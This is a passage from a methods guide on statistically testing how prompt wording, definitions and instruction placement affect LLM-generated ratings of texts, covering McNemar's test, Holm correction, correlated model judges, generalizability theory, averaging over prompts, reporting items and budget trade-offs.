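If the ratings are yes-or-no labels and the team has human labels to compare them with, it can use McNemar's test. The test uses only the texts on which exactly one of the two prompts gives the right label, and checks whether one prompt is right more often than chance would explain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes 8 errors and introduces 1. If each of those 9 items were equally likely to be a fix or a new error, a split at least that uneven would occur with probability 20/512, or about 0.04.

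When two prompts are equally accurate, random variation between runs should create about as many fixes as new errors. It therefore doesn't bias the test, though it makes real differences harder to detect. The test detects only differences in accuracy, and two prompts can be equally accurate even if they label many items differently, so researchers should always report the number of fixes and the number of new errors.

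McNemar's test also needs one pair of labels per text. The gratitude plan produces ten labels per text in each condition, so the team would have to either take the majority label (with a rule for ties) or resample by text instead of using McNemar's test.

Showing that a definition's effect depends on whether the instruction comes first or last requires a direct test of the interaction. The effect can be significant with the instruction last and non-significant with it first even when the two effects are nearly equal. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested this kind of difference between two models. A treatment won 84 to 29 with GPT-4o mini and lost 46 to 49 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the difference between those results was significant.

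These tests measure how a prompt affects ratings. Using the ratings to test whether gratitude rose between two years is a different problem. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected model ratings produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when the model's ratings agreed almost perfectly with human ones. Arawjo recommends correcting the result with a sample of human labels.

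### Many comparisons and related models

The more effects a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look real by chance. Holm's method corrects for this. With three tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. With *p*-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first result is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025.

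The correction has to cover every comparison the team ran, including unreported ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by correcting across all pairs of models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* made 40 comparisons, 28 of them specified in writing before the main data collection, and labelled the rest exploratory. The gratitude team has three planned effects. If it then notices that the placement effect looks larger for short letters, that is an idea to test in another experiment.

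Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds that researchers should decide in advance when to stop collecting data. Otherwise a team could keep adding letters until an effect became significant.

Repeating the experiment on six models gives fewer than six independent results if four come from one company. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. A team that wants to generalise across models can average the effects within each company first and then compare the companies. With only two or three companies, it is better to report each result and make no general claim.

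### Where the variation comes from

In the invented results, the choice of wordings added more uncertainty to the estimated interaction than the choice of letters did. Doubling the letters to 600 would lower the interaction's standard error from 0.049 to 0.044, while doubling the wordings to ten would lower it to 0.040 with the same number of ratings.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends this reasoning to all sources of variation at once. It splits the variation in ratings into components, called variance components, such as real differences between texts, differences in severity between prompts or models, disagreements between them about which texts deserve higher ratings, and changes between runs. Researchers can then use these components to predict how precise a different design would be.

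Kishore demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. The measure is a coefficient from 0 to 1 that shows how reliably the ratings rank the texts:

*G* = *T* / (*T* + *P*/*p* + *M*/*m* + *I*/(*pm*) + *R*/(*pmr*))

*T* is the variance between texts. *P* and *M* measure how much prompts and models change the ranking, *I* covers changes specific to one combination of prompt and model, and *R* is the variation between runs. The small letters are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. In the simulation, *T* = 1.089, *P* = 0.052, *M* = 0.154, *I* = 0.072 and *R* = 0.108, which gives these results:

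| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per text | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

More runs help little because they reduce only the last term. But Kishore chose the variances, so the table illustrates how the method works and is not evidence about real models.

Messing applied a similar method to real judges rating whether chatbot answers were safe. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The average effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. These figures are for a score averaged over 141 answers, so they don't contradict the finding in JudgeSense that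 rewording changes many individual ratings.

Rating more texts doesn't remove the variation between prompts and judges. Messing used model judges' scores for pairs of chatbot answers to compute ordinary 95% confidence intervals, each from one judge and one prompt, and checked how many contained the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 pairs, only 78% did, because the extra data had narrowed each interval around the result for its own judge and prompt.

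Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to disagree about repeated runs. Wang found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, random variation in the answers usually affects the result more than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers helps a lot. The difference may come from the task, since a model's answers can vary more when it writes out a full solution than when it gives a single number. Wang also wasn't trying to generalise across prompts. A pilot with a few dozen texts, several wordings and two runs would show whether repeated runs are likely to help in a team's own comparison.

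### When to average over prompts

If the five wordings ask for the same thing, averaging their ratings gives a better measurement than picking one. In Messing's study, people voted on which of two chatbot answers was better. Averaging 1-to-5 ratings over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with those votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges chose directly between two answers, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. Part of both gains comes from using more judges.

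Averaging ratings from prompts with and without the definition makes no sense. The happy letter about the operation might get a 1 with the definition and a 3 without it, and the average of 2 isn't the right rating under either meaning of gratitude. The same is true of two competing definitions of protest. In these cases, the team should report the results separately or choose one definition.

When it is hard to tell whether two wordings differ in meaning, it can help to read the letters whose ratings changed. If they have little in common except that they are borderline, the cause is probably noise or an accident of phrasing, and averaging the ratings from the two wordings is reasonable. If most of them are cheerful letters that thank nobody, one of the wordings probably covers general happiness as well as gratitude, and averaging would hide that difference.

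Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the prompts or models share, as with Kohli's nine judges. When Kishore built a preference for long answers into simulated ratings, the averaged ratings still passed every standard check of agreement with human raters, and only a separate test for length detected the preference.

### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, including fillers, and how the team checked that the wordings were equivalent |
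| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of use |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning level, and whether each text had its own request |
| Unusable answers | Refusals and unreadable answers in each condition, and how the team treated them |
| Mean shift | Each effect with its confidence interval, and its range across wordings |
| Item-level agreement | Identical ratings between conditions, between wordings and between runs |
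| Human labels | Agreement in each condition, and the instructions that the human raters received |
| Analysis plan | The smallest effect that matters, the planned tests and any later changes |
| Raw answers | Every answer as the model gave it, with the code |

Only the human labels can help show which prompt is better, and only if the human raters used the definition the team wants the model to apply.

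Saving raw answers matters because services retire models and people misremember settings. The service Tian used retired all seven models within about ten weeks of data collection, and Tian could repeat the study only because the models' weights were public. The first version of the paper also gave the output limit as 40 tokens, but the saved logs showed it had been 12.

### What a small team can drop first

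The second run should be cut first, except for one wording in each condition, which is enough for a rough estimate of repeat agreement. The letters should be cut next. The wordings should be cut last, because five wordings is already a small sample.

| Plan | Ratings | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 12,000 | $120 |
| Repeat only one wording per condition | 7,200 | $72 |
| Also use 150 letters instead of 300 | 3,600 | $36 |

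With the invented numbers, the smallest plan would probably lead to the same conclusions about the definition and the average placement effect. Messing's safety data also suggest that enlarging the design soon adds little precision. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many model calls. Using five prompts and eight runs with the same three judges cut it by only a further 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original design.

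Dropping a question from the comparison saves more than thinning the design. A team that already knows where its instruction will go can test only the definition, which halves the number of ratings. The money is probably better spent on human labels. Having three people rate each of 150 letters takes 450 human ratings, which will usually cost far more than $36.
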